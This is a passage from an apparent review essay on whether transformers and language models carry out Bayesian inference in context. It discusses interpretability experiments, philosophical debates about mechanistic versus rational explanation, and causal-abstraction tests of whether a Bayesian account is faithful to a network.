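The paper's own comparison of architectures is another reason for doubt. An LSTM, which has no attention heads, came within 0.009 bits of the Bayesian entropy on one-to-one rules, about as close as the transformer, which came within 0.007. Agarwal and colleagues explain that a network can solve this task by keeping track of which outputs have appeared. Ruling out those outputs gives the same forecasts as a posterior over 2.4 quintillion rules.

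A direct test of the three-stage account would be to edit a hypothesis inside the network, for example by restoring an output that the examples had ruled out and checking whether the forecast again gave it probability. The paper's interventions only remove whole parts of the network. They establish where some of the necessary computation takes place, but the Bayesian description of that computation rests on correlations.

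### A mechanism for two pieces of evidence

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, made this kind of edit on a much simpler problem. Each training item has three symbols in random order. One stands for a cause, which is plus or minus with equal probability, and the other two stand for its effects. Each effect has the same sign as the cause with probability p.

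With p = 0.8, this is the urn game with at most two draws and a plus cause in place of urn A. Each effect adds or subtracts the same amount, λ = log(p/(1 − p)), from the log-odds, so two matching effects shift the log-odds by 2λ and two conflicting ones leave them at zero. Unlike the urn, the cause sometimes appears as a symbol, so the networks are trained directly to predict it.

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters and two layers with one attention head each. Every network learned three contexts, with p set to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each context had its own six symbols. In one of the three contexts, they never trained the network to predict the cause from both effects. The network could make that prediction correctly only by applying what it had learned in the other two contexts.

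In the trained networks, each symbol's vector encodes its role (the cause or one of the effects) and its sign. One attention head takes roughly the average of the vectors seen so far. This average is positive, negative or zero along one direction, which Mohammadpour and Franke call the belief coordinate. Its value along that direction is the same for one plus effect as for two, because averaging two equal numbers gives that same number.

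The final normalization step supplies the missing count by dividing the whole vector by a measure of its size. The parts of the vectors that encode roles partly cancel when the head averages two symbols, so the vector is shorter after two effects than after one, and dividing by the smaller size makes the belief coordinate larger. The network thus multiplies the average evidence by something close to the number of observations, which gives the total.

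Two interventions support this account. Mohammadpour and Franke copied the output of one attention layer from a sequence with different evidence, and this carried over a large part of the difference between the two sequences' forecasts. Copying the other layer's output carried over almost nothing. They also pushed the activations along the belief coordinate by fixed amounts and measured two forecasts, one for the cause and one for the effect that had not yet appeared. If q is the probability of a plus cause, Bayes' rule sets the probability of a plus effect at

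pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 0.8, raising q from 0.8 to 0.94 should therefore raise the second forecast from 0.68 to 0.765. Moving one unit along the coordinate changed the log-odds of the cause by slightly less than λ. The forecast for the unseen effect changed with it by about as much as the formula requires, and the match was closest in the context with p = 0.9. Of the results described here, this is the clearest evidence that a network uses a quantity as a Bayesian predictor would use a posterior, because a single edit changed both forecasts in about the right proportion.

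The mechanism also explains why the networks' log-odds fell short of the correct value, 2λ, after two matching effects in the context with withheld training. The vector had shrunk only 67% as much as in the other contexts, so the final step amplified the evidence too little.

Even here, the network averages the symbols again at each position and rescales the result, rather than revising an earlier posterior. This fits the representation claim but not the updating claim. The counting method also depends on how three roles cancel, and it only has to count to two, so a network with 50 examples in its prompt would probably need a different one. Mohammadpour and Franke say that their results do not transfer directly to large models.

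### Function vectors in language models

The best-known internal finding about in-context learning in language models concerns tasks rather than probabilities. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) averaged the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts for the same task. When they added the resulting vector to the model's activations on a prompt with no useful examples, the model performed the task. This intervention had the largest effect in the largest models, and almost no effect when they added the vector in late layers.

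Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the heads that produce these vectors with induction heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They scored each head by taking prompts with shuffled answers, replacing the head's output with its average for the correct task, and measuring how much the probability of the right answer rose. They then disabled the top-scoring heads of each type and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt.

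Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Because some heads score highly on both measures, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test while leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads intact. In models with over a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Earlier researchers had credited induction heads partly because of this overlap. They had also measured in-context learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads do matter more on that measure in all but the smallest models. So researchers who disable parts of a model can misidentify which parts produce an ability if two mechanisms overlap or if they measure a different ability.

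In the Pythia models, many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000.

A function vector resembles the task vector in Gibson and colleagues' networks, but that doesn't make it a posterior. A posterior represents how strongly the examples in one particular prompt favour a task, and averaging over many ten-example prompts removes that information. The vector could be a mixture of tasks weighted by their probabilities, or a label for the single task the model selected. One test would be to give a model examples that fit two tasks to different degrees and check whether the heads' output shifts in proportion to the odds. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on clear-cut tasks, so their experiments identify which heads matter but don't test whether the heads' output depends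 on the strength of the evidence.

### Uncertainty and hidden contexts

The follow-up by Agarwal and colleagues looks for uncertainty in language models. The team gave models up to eight labelled words, such as "happy is positive", and computed a posterior from a formula that treats each label as 90% reliable. In the last layer, the position of the models' activations along one main axis correlated strongly with the entropy of that posterior. This is only weak evidence of Bayesian computation, because a model completes its prediction in the last layer, so something there has to vary with the prediction's uncertainty.

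Agarwal and colleagues then tested the axis by removing it in Pythia-410M. This destroyed the ordering by entropy in that layer, while removing random axes did not. But the model's Bayesian-like behaviour did not get correspondingly worse. They conclude that the axis is a "privileged readout" of uncertainty, not a bottleneck that the computation has to pass through.

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) studied a hidden context that switches without warning. A model sees one of four nonsense words, answers "left" or "right", and is told how much money the answer earned. When the context switches, the correct answer for every word reverses. A model that infers the switch from its first mistake can immediately answer the other words correctly, while one that memorizes each word separately has to relearn all four.

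In 16.2% of sessions, the open-weight base models did significantly better than chance on the first new word after that mistake. Probes read the context from the higher layers more accurately in these sessions than in the others (92% against 84%), and a probe that Zeng and Wang trained on some words transferred better to the rest. But just before each new word appeared, probes could read the context about 90% of the time even in sessions where the model failed to infer the switch, so the information was often present without guiding the answers.

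Zeng and Wang also used training to adjust models so that the difference between the two contexts pointed in a similar direction for every combination of answer and outcome. The share of sessions with successful inference rose to 43.2%. The change helped much more in the middle and higher layers than in the lower ones, which links the geometry to the behaviour. However, the experimenter must sort activations by the hidden context to make this adjustment, so training gives the model information about what it has to infer. Training also changes the weights, which alters much more than the geometry.

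The task would reveal little about a posterior in any case, because its feedback is completely reliable. For a model that has learned the rules, one mistake is enough to identify the active context. The ideal probability of that context jumps from near zero to one, so a simple switch would behave the same way as a system that weighs evidence.

### Four readings of a missing circuit

None of these studies identifies a posterior update in a large language model. That could be because nobody has looked properly, the tools are too weak, the computation is spread over many components, or the model does something else.

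At present, the simplest explanation for why no mechanism is known in large models is that few studies have looked for one. Many of the closest behavioural fits come from studies that compared only outputs, such as Feder and Urbanke's, and the work on function vectors looked for the parts of a model that affect accuracy. If existing methods quickly found a mechanism, that would favour this explanation. Gibson and colleagues had that kind of success with Markov chains, as did Mohammadpour and Franke with hidden causes. The equivalent experiment in a language model would use prompts that fit two known tasks to different degrees. An experimenter would look for a direction in the activations that tracks the odds between the tasks, shift the activations along it by a fixed amount, and check whether the answers to several questions change as the posterior predictive does.

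If careful searches for a mechanism failed, we would have reason to suspect the tools. The best way to test a tool is to check whether it finds the mechanism in a network where the mechanism is already known. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that perfectly predicts the process with 36 belief states, but a linear regression cannot read the beliefs from its activations. Their method would therefore find nothing, even though the network's designer knows how it works. A failed search is informative only if the same method has succeeded on a comparable mechanism.

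If a computation is spread across many components, changing any one of them should have little effect, while changing the right group together should shift the forecasts by the predicted amount. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that removing the axis from Pythia-410M did so little because uncertainty is distributed in this way. The result is equally consistent with the model never having used the axis. Researchers can explain away any failure by saying the computation is distributed, just as they can with an unrestricted prior, unless they list the components and predict what happens when all of them change at once.

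The last possibility is that the model makes similar forecasts by a method in which nothing acts like a posterior. The best evidence would be a complete alternative circuit that reproduces the model's errors as well as its successes. Without one, a failure that the alternative predicts and Bayes' rule does not would also be evidence. Dalal and colleagues' network, which recognized shifts among fixed symbols but not among renamed ones, is a behavioural example. An induction head is harder to classify. It never compares candidate chains, but its forecasts come close to those of the generalizing predictor. Whether it uses a different method or carries out the same inference in another way depends on how closely a network's parts must correspond to the variables in the Bayesian model.

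## Can a theory of behaviour explain anything without a mechanism?

Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades about whether a model that predicts behaviour also explains it, mostly in studies of the human mind. Bayesian models predicted much of what people do when they combine sight with touch or sort objects into categories. But nobody knew how the brain produced this behaviour, and critics doubted that the models explained it.

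The positions are easier to compare on a single question: why does a network trained on a moderate number of tasks handle new tasks well at first, then lose that ability as training continues?

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the shift from generalizing to memorizing by a trade-off in their formula. The memorizing predictor has a lower training loss, and this eventually outweighs the generalizing predictor's simplicity. They give this explanation without referring to any part of the network.

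A mechanistic account explains behaviour by identifying the parts of the network that produce it. In classification, networks generalize with an induction head, which finds the matching item in the prompt and copies its label. Once a network has stored the labels in its weights, it no longer needs to copy them, so the induction head matters less and less. The dispute is over whether this account and the Bayesian trade-off are both explanations, and whether the trade-off could be one if nobody had found the induction head.

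### Marr's levels and rational analysis

Most participants start from a distinction the neuroscientist David Marr drew in 1982. Zednik and Jäkel (2014), in *How does Bayesian reverse-engineering work?*, summarize it as three levels at which researchers can study a system that processes information. At the computational level, they ask what the system does and why. At the algorithmic level, they ask what procedure it follows, and at the implementation level, which physical parts carry out that procedure.

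In the two-urn game, the computational level covers the problem of forecasting the next ball from an unknown urn and why the posterior predictive is the best solution. The updater, the counter and the table are three procedures for solving that problem, so they belong to the algorithmic level. The implementation level covers how a procedure is physically carried out. The counter, for example, could run on a laptop or as a row of pebbles. In a transformer, "average the codes for neighbouring pairs of states" describes an algorithm, and "the second attention head does the averaging" describes its implementation.

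Marr thought that the levels constrain each other only loosely, so many different algorithms could solve the same problem. He also thought it hopeless to begin at the lowest level. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, since the shape of a wing makes sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. But he thought a complete understanding required work at all three levels, so both sides of the later dispute can quote him.

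The psychologist John Anderson turned the computational level into a method called rational analysis. The researcher specifies the system's goal, environment and limits, derives the best behaviour given all three, and compares it with what the system does. Anderson described the result as an explanation "at a level of abstraction above specific mechanistic proposals". For a neural network, Wurgaft and colleagues take the environment to be the distribution of training data and the goal to be the training objective. The limits come from the architecture and the training algorithm.

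Rational analysis can produce surprising predictions about large models. For example, a system trained to predict text should lean towards answers that are common in text, even when a question has only one correct answer. McCoy and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 in 2023. The model counted letters correctly more often when the answer was 30 than when it was 29, and 30 appears over four times as often in ordinary text. The researchers needed no access to the weights, which OpenAI has never released, and someone searching for a counting circuit would have had no obvious reason to compare those two numbers.

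### What the trade-off explains

The most persuasive argument for calling the trade-off an explanation is that it applies to balls and urns, regression and classification alike. The one-layer transformer that Wurgaft and colleagues used for balls and urns never formed an induction head, but it still generalized for a while and then memorized. The decline of the induction head therefore cannot be the general reason why generalization fades, even if it is how generalization fades in classification.

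Tracing every circuit in all three kinds of network, through every step of training, would give three detailed histories but might not explain why networks with such different parts all generalize first and memorize later. The trade-off offers a reason. In each case, the memorizing solution fits the training data better but needs a longer description.

Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, argues that some psychological models, such as those of object recognition and categorization, can meet the usual standards for explanations without describing a mechanism. He also rejects attempts to show that such models are really mechanistic.

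The trade-off also predicts what would happen if conditions were different, which many philosophers take to be a mark of explanation. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but forcing the needle up does not prevent one. Changing the number of training tasks, by contrast, changes how long a network generalizes, in the direction the formula predicts. The number of tasks is thus a cause of the outcome, and the formula describes fairly well how the outcome depends on it.

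Two other groups arrived at a similar trade-off by different routes. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, Elmoznino and colleagues showed that training on next-token prediction favours solutions that combine low loss with low complexity. Carroll and colleagues studied regression networks using a theory of how many parameter settings produce nearly the same function, and derived odds between the two solutions that are similar in form to Wurgaft and colleagues' odds. This agreement makes it more likely that some such trade-off is real. But it weakens the support for Wurgaft and colleagues' particular assumptions, because a good fit to the formula cannot show which assumptions are true if different ones lead to nearly the same formula.

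### Does predictive power show faithfulness?

Wurgaft and colleagues also write that the predictive power of their Bayesian model "corroborates its faithfulness". Faithfulness usually means how well an explanation describes the way a model reaches its outputs, rather than just how well it matches them. But the researchers say in an appendix that they offer no mechanistic account of how training implements the trade-off, or of how the network weights the two solutions when it responds to a prompt.

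The two statements are compatible if the model is meant to describe the pressures that shape a network during training. Accurate predictions about new training runs are evidence for that, but much weaker evidence about what happens inside the trained network. Suppose a network forecasts 0.66 after red, red, blue, and the formula reproduces this number by mixing the two predictors' forecasts in a ratio of three to one. The network might contain a circuit for each predictor and blend their outputs in that ratio, or it might have a single circuit whose forecast happens to fall between the two predictors' forecasts.

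Zednik and Jäkel describe the same step from prediction to mechanism in neuroscience and call the resulting position Bayesian realism. The realist argues that if people's behaviour is close to the Bayesian optimum, the brain probably represents probabilities and combines them by Bayes' rule. This resembles the classic argument that the success of our best scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not true. Zednik and Jäkel quote Ma and colleagues, who wrote in 2006 that near-optimal behaviour "implies that neurons both represent probability distributions" and combine them roughly by Bayes' rule. In the terms used earlier for language models, the realist infers the representation and updating claims from the matching claim.

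Zednik and Jäkel find the evidence for this inference weak. They cite Maloney and Mamassian, who showed in 2009 that many procedures reproduce the choices of a Bayesian observer, including a suitably prepared lookup table. A further objection applies to neural networks. Training with log loss pushes any network towards the Bayesian forecasts, however the network computes them, so a close match is unsurprising even if nothing inside the network resembles a posterior.

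A theory's good fit to a model's behaviour is evidence only against mechanisms that would have produced different behaviour. For example, Wurgaft and colleagues' results rule out a network that memorizes from the start, but they do not favour a blend of two circuits over a single circuit.

### The mechanist requirement

Some philosophers deny that a theory explains anything if it leaves out the mechanism. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if it plausibly maps onto the mechanism. Its variables must correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts. They hold that a model without such a mapping only redescribes the phenomenon, even if it predicts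 it well.

One of Kaplan and Craver's examples is the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of finger movements, published in 1985. People who swing both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up will at some point switch involuntarily to moving them in mirror image. The model is an equation for the relative timing of the two fingers, with no terms for nerves or muscles. It predicts that the switch will happen and when, but by Kaplan and Craver's standard the equation alone does not explain why.

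Franklin-Hall (2016) writes in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that the models mechanists most often reject treat the system as a black box and consist of a single principle for getting from inputs to outputs. A Bayesian predictor compared only with a network's outputs fits that description.

Wurgaft and colleagues' formula is a harder case. It explains a change over the course of training, so the relevant mechanism includes the training process as well as the finished network. The loss term has a plausible counterpart in the training process, which adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. If memorizing lowers the loss by more, training pushes the network more strongly towards it. The complexity term has no known counterpart, since nobody has identified anything in a transformer that corresponds to the size of a compressed file.

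Whether a partial mapping between the formula and a mechanism is enough depends on how strictly one reads the requirement. Kaplan and Craver's wording suggests that every variable needs a counterpart in the mechanism, in which case the formula would not count as an explanation. In another paper that year, Kaplan required only that at least one variable or relation in the model correspond to something in the mechanism. On that reading, the formula has some explanatory force and would have more if someone found out what the complexity term measures.

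Mechanists also distinguish models of how a system could work from models of how it actually works, a distinction that Weiskopf finds useful too. Describing a network as a blend of two predictors is at present a model of how it could work. Gibson and colleagues came much closer to a model of how networks actually work when they traced circuits in networks trained on Markov chains, because they removed and replaced the parts and measured the effect. For a strict mechanist, a good answer to the question about fading would follow those circuits through training. It would show the task recognition head gaining influence over the forecasts as the induction head loses it, and identify what in the training process causes this change.

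Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation requires a mechanism. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, argues against Kaplan and Craver's thesis that all explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic. The one-layer urn network shows a drawback of applying that thesis here. If only mechanisms explain, then the fading of generalization has separate explanations in urns and in classification, and the resemblance between the two cases is unexplained until someone finds a shared mechanism. A mechanist can reply that the shared mechanism is the training algorithm, described abstractly. This seems reasonable, but it brings the two positions close together, since the trade-off is also an abstract description of what training does.

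### The quarrel over Bayesian psychology

Psychologists had a more concrete version of this argument. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, objected to research that tries to explain behaviour from rational principles without reference to psychological or neural processes. They called this approach Bayesian Fundamentalism and compared it to behaviourism, the early twentieth-century movement that studied only stimuli and responses. They recommended Bayesian Enlightenment, which combines rational analysis with research on mechanisms.

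The journal printed a set of replies. Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011) answered in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that the criticism would be fair if Bayesian Fundamentalism existed, but it does not. They said Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms, representations and ultimately neural circuits. Holyoak and Lu (2011) argued in *What the Bayesian framework has contributed to understanding cognition* that comparing several Bayesian models had settled old controversies in research on how people learn about causes, and had guided the design of better algorithmic models. *Enlightenment grows from fundamentals* (2011) accepted the goal of combining the two kinds of analysis but called the dichotomy false, because the enlightened work depends on the fundamental work.

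The replies did not agree about what a Bayesian model claims, however. Gopnik, in *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*, proposed that Bayesian inference is one of the mechanisms by which children learn, which is a claim about what goes on inside the child. Griffiths and colleagues had avoided any such claim in 2010, writing, in a passage that Zednik and Jäkel quote, that probabilistic models do not require people to represent probability distributions or to use Bayes' rule explicitly. Jones and Love titled their response to their critics *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*.

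Research on transformers has the same ambiguity. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that, to understand how networks generalize, "it may be enough to observe the structure of the data" and assume a nearly optimal learner with certain limits. This is close to the position that Jones and Love attacked. Elsewhere, Wurgaft and colleagues call for connecting their model to circuits and training dynamics. Their paper contains support both for and against the view that their theory is incomplete without that connection.

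Bowers and Davis (2012) were harsher in *Bayesian just-so stories in cognitive psychology and neuroscience*. They argued that the theories are unfalsifiable because researchers can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the penalties for errors in many arbitrary ways. They also thought that many of the important constraints on the mind come from biology, evolutionary history and the way it processes information, not from the problem being solved. The result, they wrote, is a set of analyses "that can be used to explain almost any behavior as optimal".

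*How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* raises two related problems with how researchers choose which tasks to study and which model to fit to each. If they report mainly the tasks on which people look Bayesian, or pick a new model whenever the old one fails, the results as a whole will make the theory look more successful than it is.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed the aims of Bayesian modelling and how researchers use it, and had not compared it with specific alternatives. In a rejoinder, Bowers and Davis wrote that Bayesian modellers claim to explain behaviour by its purpose, but that it is not always clear whether this adds anything to the observation that human performance is near optimal.

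The rejoinder is right that explaining behaviour by its optimality requires some process that tends to produce optimal behaviour. For human abilities, that process is evolution or learning, and researchers usually have to guess what environment it took place in and what it favoured. For a neural network, the training data and the objective are on record, and anyone with the computing power can train another network on different data to see what changes. These checks make it much easier to expose an unfounded explanation of this kind for a transformer than for the human mind.

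Transient generalization shows a limit of this advantage. The training objective favours the memorizing predictor at every stage, since that predictor has the lowest loss on the training tasks. So the objective explains why a network ends up memorizing, but not why it generalizes first. To explain that, Wurgaft and colleagues assume that networks are biased towards simple solutions and that further training brings diminishing returns. Both assumptions are claims about how transformers learn, and optimality alone can't support them. Here Bowers and Davis's point about processing constraints applies to networks as much as to people.

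Wurgaft and colleagues' formula made predictions that could have failed, so the charge that such theories can fit any result applies less well to it. Their choice of settings is more open to criticism, because they picked ones in which two predictors account for nearly all of the behaviour.

### Models that guide the search

Zednik and Jäkel reject Bayesian realism, but they are also dissatisfied with the opposite position, which they call instrumentalism. An instrumentalist uses a Bayesian model to describe and predict behaviour and takes no view about the algorithm. This is logically safe, since infinitely many algorithms can compute the same function. But the model then gives researchers no principled help in finding out which one the brain uses.

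Zednik and Jäkel's alternative, pragmatic Bayesianism, is to use a good behavioural model to guide the search for an algorithm. Of the infinitely many possible algorithms, people have worked out only a small number. Once researchers have described a behaviour as Bayesian inference, they can start by testing the algorithms that statisticians and computer scientists have already developed for that inference. Zednik and Jäkel compare this to the rules of thumb people use to search any large set of possible solutions. A rule of thumb can miss the right answer, but using it is justified if it makes the search manageable.

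One example is Anderson's theory of how people sort objects into categories. Anderson paired his rational analysis with an algorithm from artificial intelligence that matched the human data available at the time, and he suspected that it was close to optimal. In 2010 Sanborn and colleagues showed that this is not always true. They proposed two replacements from statistics and compared all three algorithms with experimental results. The best was particle filtering, which keeps a limited number of guesses about the categories and revises them as each new object arrives. None of the three algorithms needs to store a full prior or apply Bayes' rule to every hypothesis, yet researchers found all three by starting from a Bayesian model.

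Gibson and colleagues' study of Markov chains fits this pattern. They used four Bayesian predictors to decide which kinds of behaviour to distinguish, then found a circuit for each kind. One of those circuits, the induction head, never compares candidate chains, so they would have missed it if they had searched only for things that look like a posterior.

Starting from a Bayesian framework can also influence how researchers describe what they find. Zednik and Jäkel discuss spontaneous brain activity, the firing of neurons when there is nothing to see or hear. Neuroscientists had long treated it as noise. Fiser and colleagues, who thought of the brain as drawing samples from a posterior, suggested in 2010 that without a stimulus the samples come from the prior. This interesting hypothesis might be right, but it came first from the Bayesian framework, not from observations of neurons. There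 is a similar risk that Agarwal and colleagues' description of their transformer as eliminating hypotheses comes from the framework rather than from what they observed in the model.

On this view, the trade-off between loss and complexity partly explains why generalization fades, and it is mainly useful for suggesting what to look for. The formula penalizes memorizing because it requires a table of tasks. If the formula is roughly right, some part of the network should serve as that table and become harder to train as the table gets longer.

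The second MLP in Gibson and colleagues' networks is already a candidate, as it retrieves the stored chains and seems to have a limited capacity. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with wider MLP layers memorize more. The two results come from different tasks, so they may have different causes. But they suggest an experiment that neither group ran, which is to widen only the second MLP and see whether the time at which generalization fades changes as the formula predicts for a smaller complexity penalty.

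### Explanation by efficiency

Another middle position comes from neuroscience. Many brain areas perform an operation called normalization, in which the response of each neuron is divided by the combined activity of a group of neurons. The circuits that do this differ between areas. Some philosophers argue that describing any one circuit therefore cannot explain why the operation is so common. In their view, it is common because it encodes information efficiently.

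In 2010 Olsen and colleagues applied this idea to the fruit fly's sense of smell. If two neurons always respond together, the second adds nothing to what the first signals, so an efficient code should keep their responses fairly independent. In a computer simulation, normalization made the responses less correlated, which agreed with recordings from the fly. The simulation was a good way to find out what normalization achieves, but it was no use as a description of the circuit because it represented each neuron by a single number and included 24 of about 50 types.

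Mechanists also have an answer to this. *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* rejects the conclusion, drawn from these widespread operations, that neuroscience has a separate, non-mechanistic style of explanation. One can also accept that efficiency explains why an operation is common and still need the circuit to explain why a particular fly responds as it does to a particular smell.

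Someone who accepts explanations by efficiency should accept the trade-off as the right kind of answer to the question about fading. A table of tasks is complex, and a network acquires one only after enough training has made it worthwhile. But while researchers can measure the correlation between neurons directly in both the fly and the simulation, they have so far only estimated how complex a table is for a transformer. They get the estimate from file-compression programs, then adjust it by an exponent fitted to the network's behaviour. Until they can measure that complexity independently, the explanation by efficiency remains partly untested.

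### What each answer gets right

The two answers lead to different predictions about the effects of changing the training, so comparing them on specific changes is more informative than asking which one counts as an explanation.

| Change to training | The trade-off | The circuits |
|---|---|---|
| More tasks | Predicts that generalization lasts longer, which held in the urn experiments | A memorizing circuit has more to store, but nobody has derived the timing from this |
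| A one-layer network with no induction head | Predicts the same fading, which Wurgaft and colleagues observed | The account from classification does not apply |
| Slower learning in the induction head alone | Predicts no change unless someone refits its constants | Explains why Gibson and colleagues' networks then needed about twice as many chains to generalize |
| A constant learning rate | Predicts complete memorization in the end, but many networks stopped short of it | No explanation so far |

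A developer deciding how many tasks to include in a training set would learn more from the trade-off than from the circuits. Someone trying to preserve generalization by altering one component would need to know the circuits, since the formula has no variable for how fast a single head learns. Kaplan and Craver would count only the circuits as an explanation. But if explaining an outcome means identifying what it depends on, then the trade-off and the circuits each explain part of it, and the constant learning rate shows that something else matters too.

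Measuring complexity in the network itself would do the most to connect the Bayesian theory to a mechanism. Carroll and colleagues use such a measure, based on how many parameters a solution effectively occupies. It depends on the architecture, as the complexity of a real circuit should. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, it cannot be estimated directly for an idealized Bayesian predictor, which is why Carroll and colleagues analyse the timing only qualitatively. If someone could measure the complexity of the two solutions inside a trained network, and the formula predicted the fading as well with those values as it does with compressed file sizes, the complexity term would correspond to something in the network, as mechanists ask.

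## What would make a Bayesian account faithful to a model?

If a variable in a Bayesian theory corresponds to something inside a network, then changing that thing should change the network's predictions as the theory implies. Researchers can test this without first settling what counts as an explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces people, from a faithful one, which accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. People often confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that played no part in the prediction.

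Bayesian accounts are especially plausible because a sensible person given the same examples would weigh the evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against asking people to judge faithfulness, since anyone who could do so would already understand the model. They also advise against scoring explanations against correct answers, because a faithful explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too. The optimal forecast is a kind of correct answer, so closeness to it can't be the only test of a Bayesian account. Feder and Urbanke's scrambled codes were a better test in this respect, because the theory had to predict the network's errors.

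Jacovi and Goldberg also found that many existing tests of faithfulness rely on the unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that were true, a close match in forecasts would be enough to show that a Bayesian account is faithful. The updater and the table from the urn game are a counterexample, because they make the same forecasts for up to ten draws but compute them differently. Matching forecasts are still necessary, since an explanation that implies different predictions from the model's cannot be faithful, but further support has to come from evidence about the network's internal computation.

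### Swapping one belief for another

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm accurately summarises a more complicated system. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose it as a foundation for research on the mechanisms of neural networks.

To use it, a researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables that affect one another and assigns each variable its own part of the network's activations. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations assigned to one variable. They then run the network on another input, the base, replace the corresponding activations with the recorded ones, and let the computation continue. This swap is called an interchange intervention. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short,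 is the share of swaps on which the outputs agree.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" only if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Suppose the base input is (triangle, triangle) and (triangle, square), and the source input is (square, triangle) and (triangle, triangle). Each has one matching pair, so the answer to both is "false". If the researcher copies the result for the first pair from the source run into the base run, neither pair counts as matching, and the network should answer "true".

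In the urn game, a Bayesian theory has three variables, which are the draws, the posterior for urn A and the forecast. Take red, red, blue as the base and blue, blue, blue as the source. After three blues, the odds on urn A are 1 to 64, so its posterior is 1/65, or about 0.015. If the researcher moves this posterior into the base run, the forecast of red should be

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.015 ≈ 0.21.

The network's input is still red, red, blue, for which it normally forecasts 0.68. If the theory is faithful and the researcher has found the right part of the network, the forecast should drop to 0.21.

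A purely behavioural account has only two variables, the draws and the forecast, so it has no intermediate variable to swap. Geiger and colleagues point out that a causal model of this kind can fit any pattern of inputs and outputs. They also show that ordinary accuracy is the special case of swap accuracy in which the source and the base are the same input, so the swap changes nothing.

Some swaps should have no effect. The posterior for A is 0.8 after one red ball and after red, red, blue, so swapping the posteriors of these two runs should leave both forecasts at 0.68. If the forecasts change, the swapped part contains something else that the network uses. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a related method, causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis with replacements that should preserve the model's behaviour.

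### Why one forecast is a weak test

The drop from 0.68 to 0.21 is easy to produce by other means, because in the two-urn game the forecast itself encodes the posterior. The correct answer in the urn test is the source run's own forecast, so a researcher who copied that finished forecast just before the network's output would see exactly the predicted change. Even the table program would pass if the researcher copied the entry it had just looked up. The shapes test is harder to pass this way because its correct answer, "true", is not the output of either run.

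Giving the balls a second property makes the test harder. Suppose that 90% of the balls in urn A and 10% of those in urn B are large, and that size and colour are independent within each urn. The network is given only the colours of the earlier balls and must predict either the colour or the size of the next one. The probability that the next ball is large is 0.1 + 0.8 × the posterior probability of urn A. This gives 0.74 after red, red, blue and 0.11 after blue, blue, blue.

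One swap should now change both forecasts. If the source run ended with a question about colour and the base run with a question about size, the correct answer after the swap is 0.11, which neither run produced. The network can produce 0.11 only by using the imported state to answer a question that was not in the source run.

A researcher could still pass the test by copying the network's entire state, which would carry over everything about the source run. Asking the network for the colour of the first ball would reveal this, because the posterior does not determine that colour.

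| What the researcher copies | Forecast of red | Forecast of large | First ball recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something the network does not use | 0.68 | 0.74 | Red |
| The finished forecast of red | 0.21 | 0.74 | Red |
| The posterior for urn A | 0.21 | 0.11 | Red |
| The entire state | 0.21 | 0.11 | Blue |

These tests concern only the representation claim. To test the updating claim, the researcher can add another red ball to the input after the swap. A network that revises its stored posterior will multiply the swapped-in odds of 1 to 64 by four and forecast red with probability 0.235. If the network instead recounts all the balls at every position, the swap won't affect this forecast, which will be 0.765, the usual value after three reds and a blue.

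No trained network will match these numbers exactly, so the tests need a measure of closeness. Geiger and colleagues let the researcher choose how to measure the distance between two outputs, which interventions to include and how to summarise the results. Each choice matters for a theory about probabilities. If the researcher compares only the likelier colour, a network that forecasts red with probability 0.45 after the swap will count as correct, since 0.45 and 0.21 both favour blue. An average can also hide a few large errors, which is a reason to report the worst case as well.

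### Steering as a change of belief

Language models have no known posterior to swap, but researchers can push their activations in a chosen direction, a method called activation steering. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that examples and steering both change a model's belief in a latent concept, examples by supplying evidence and steering by changing the prior.

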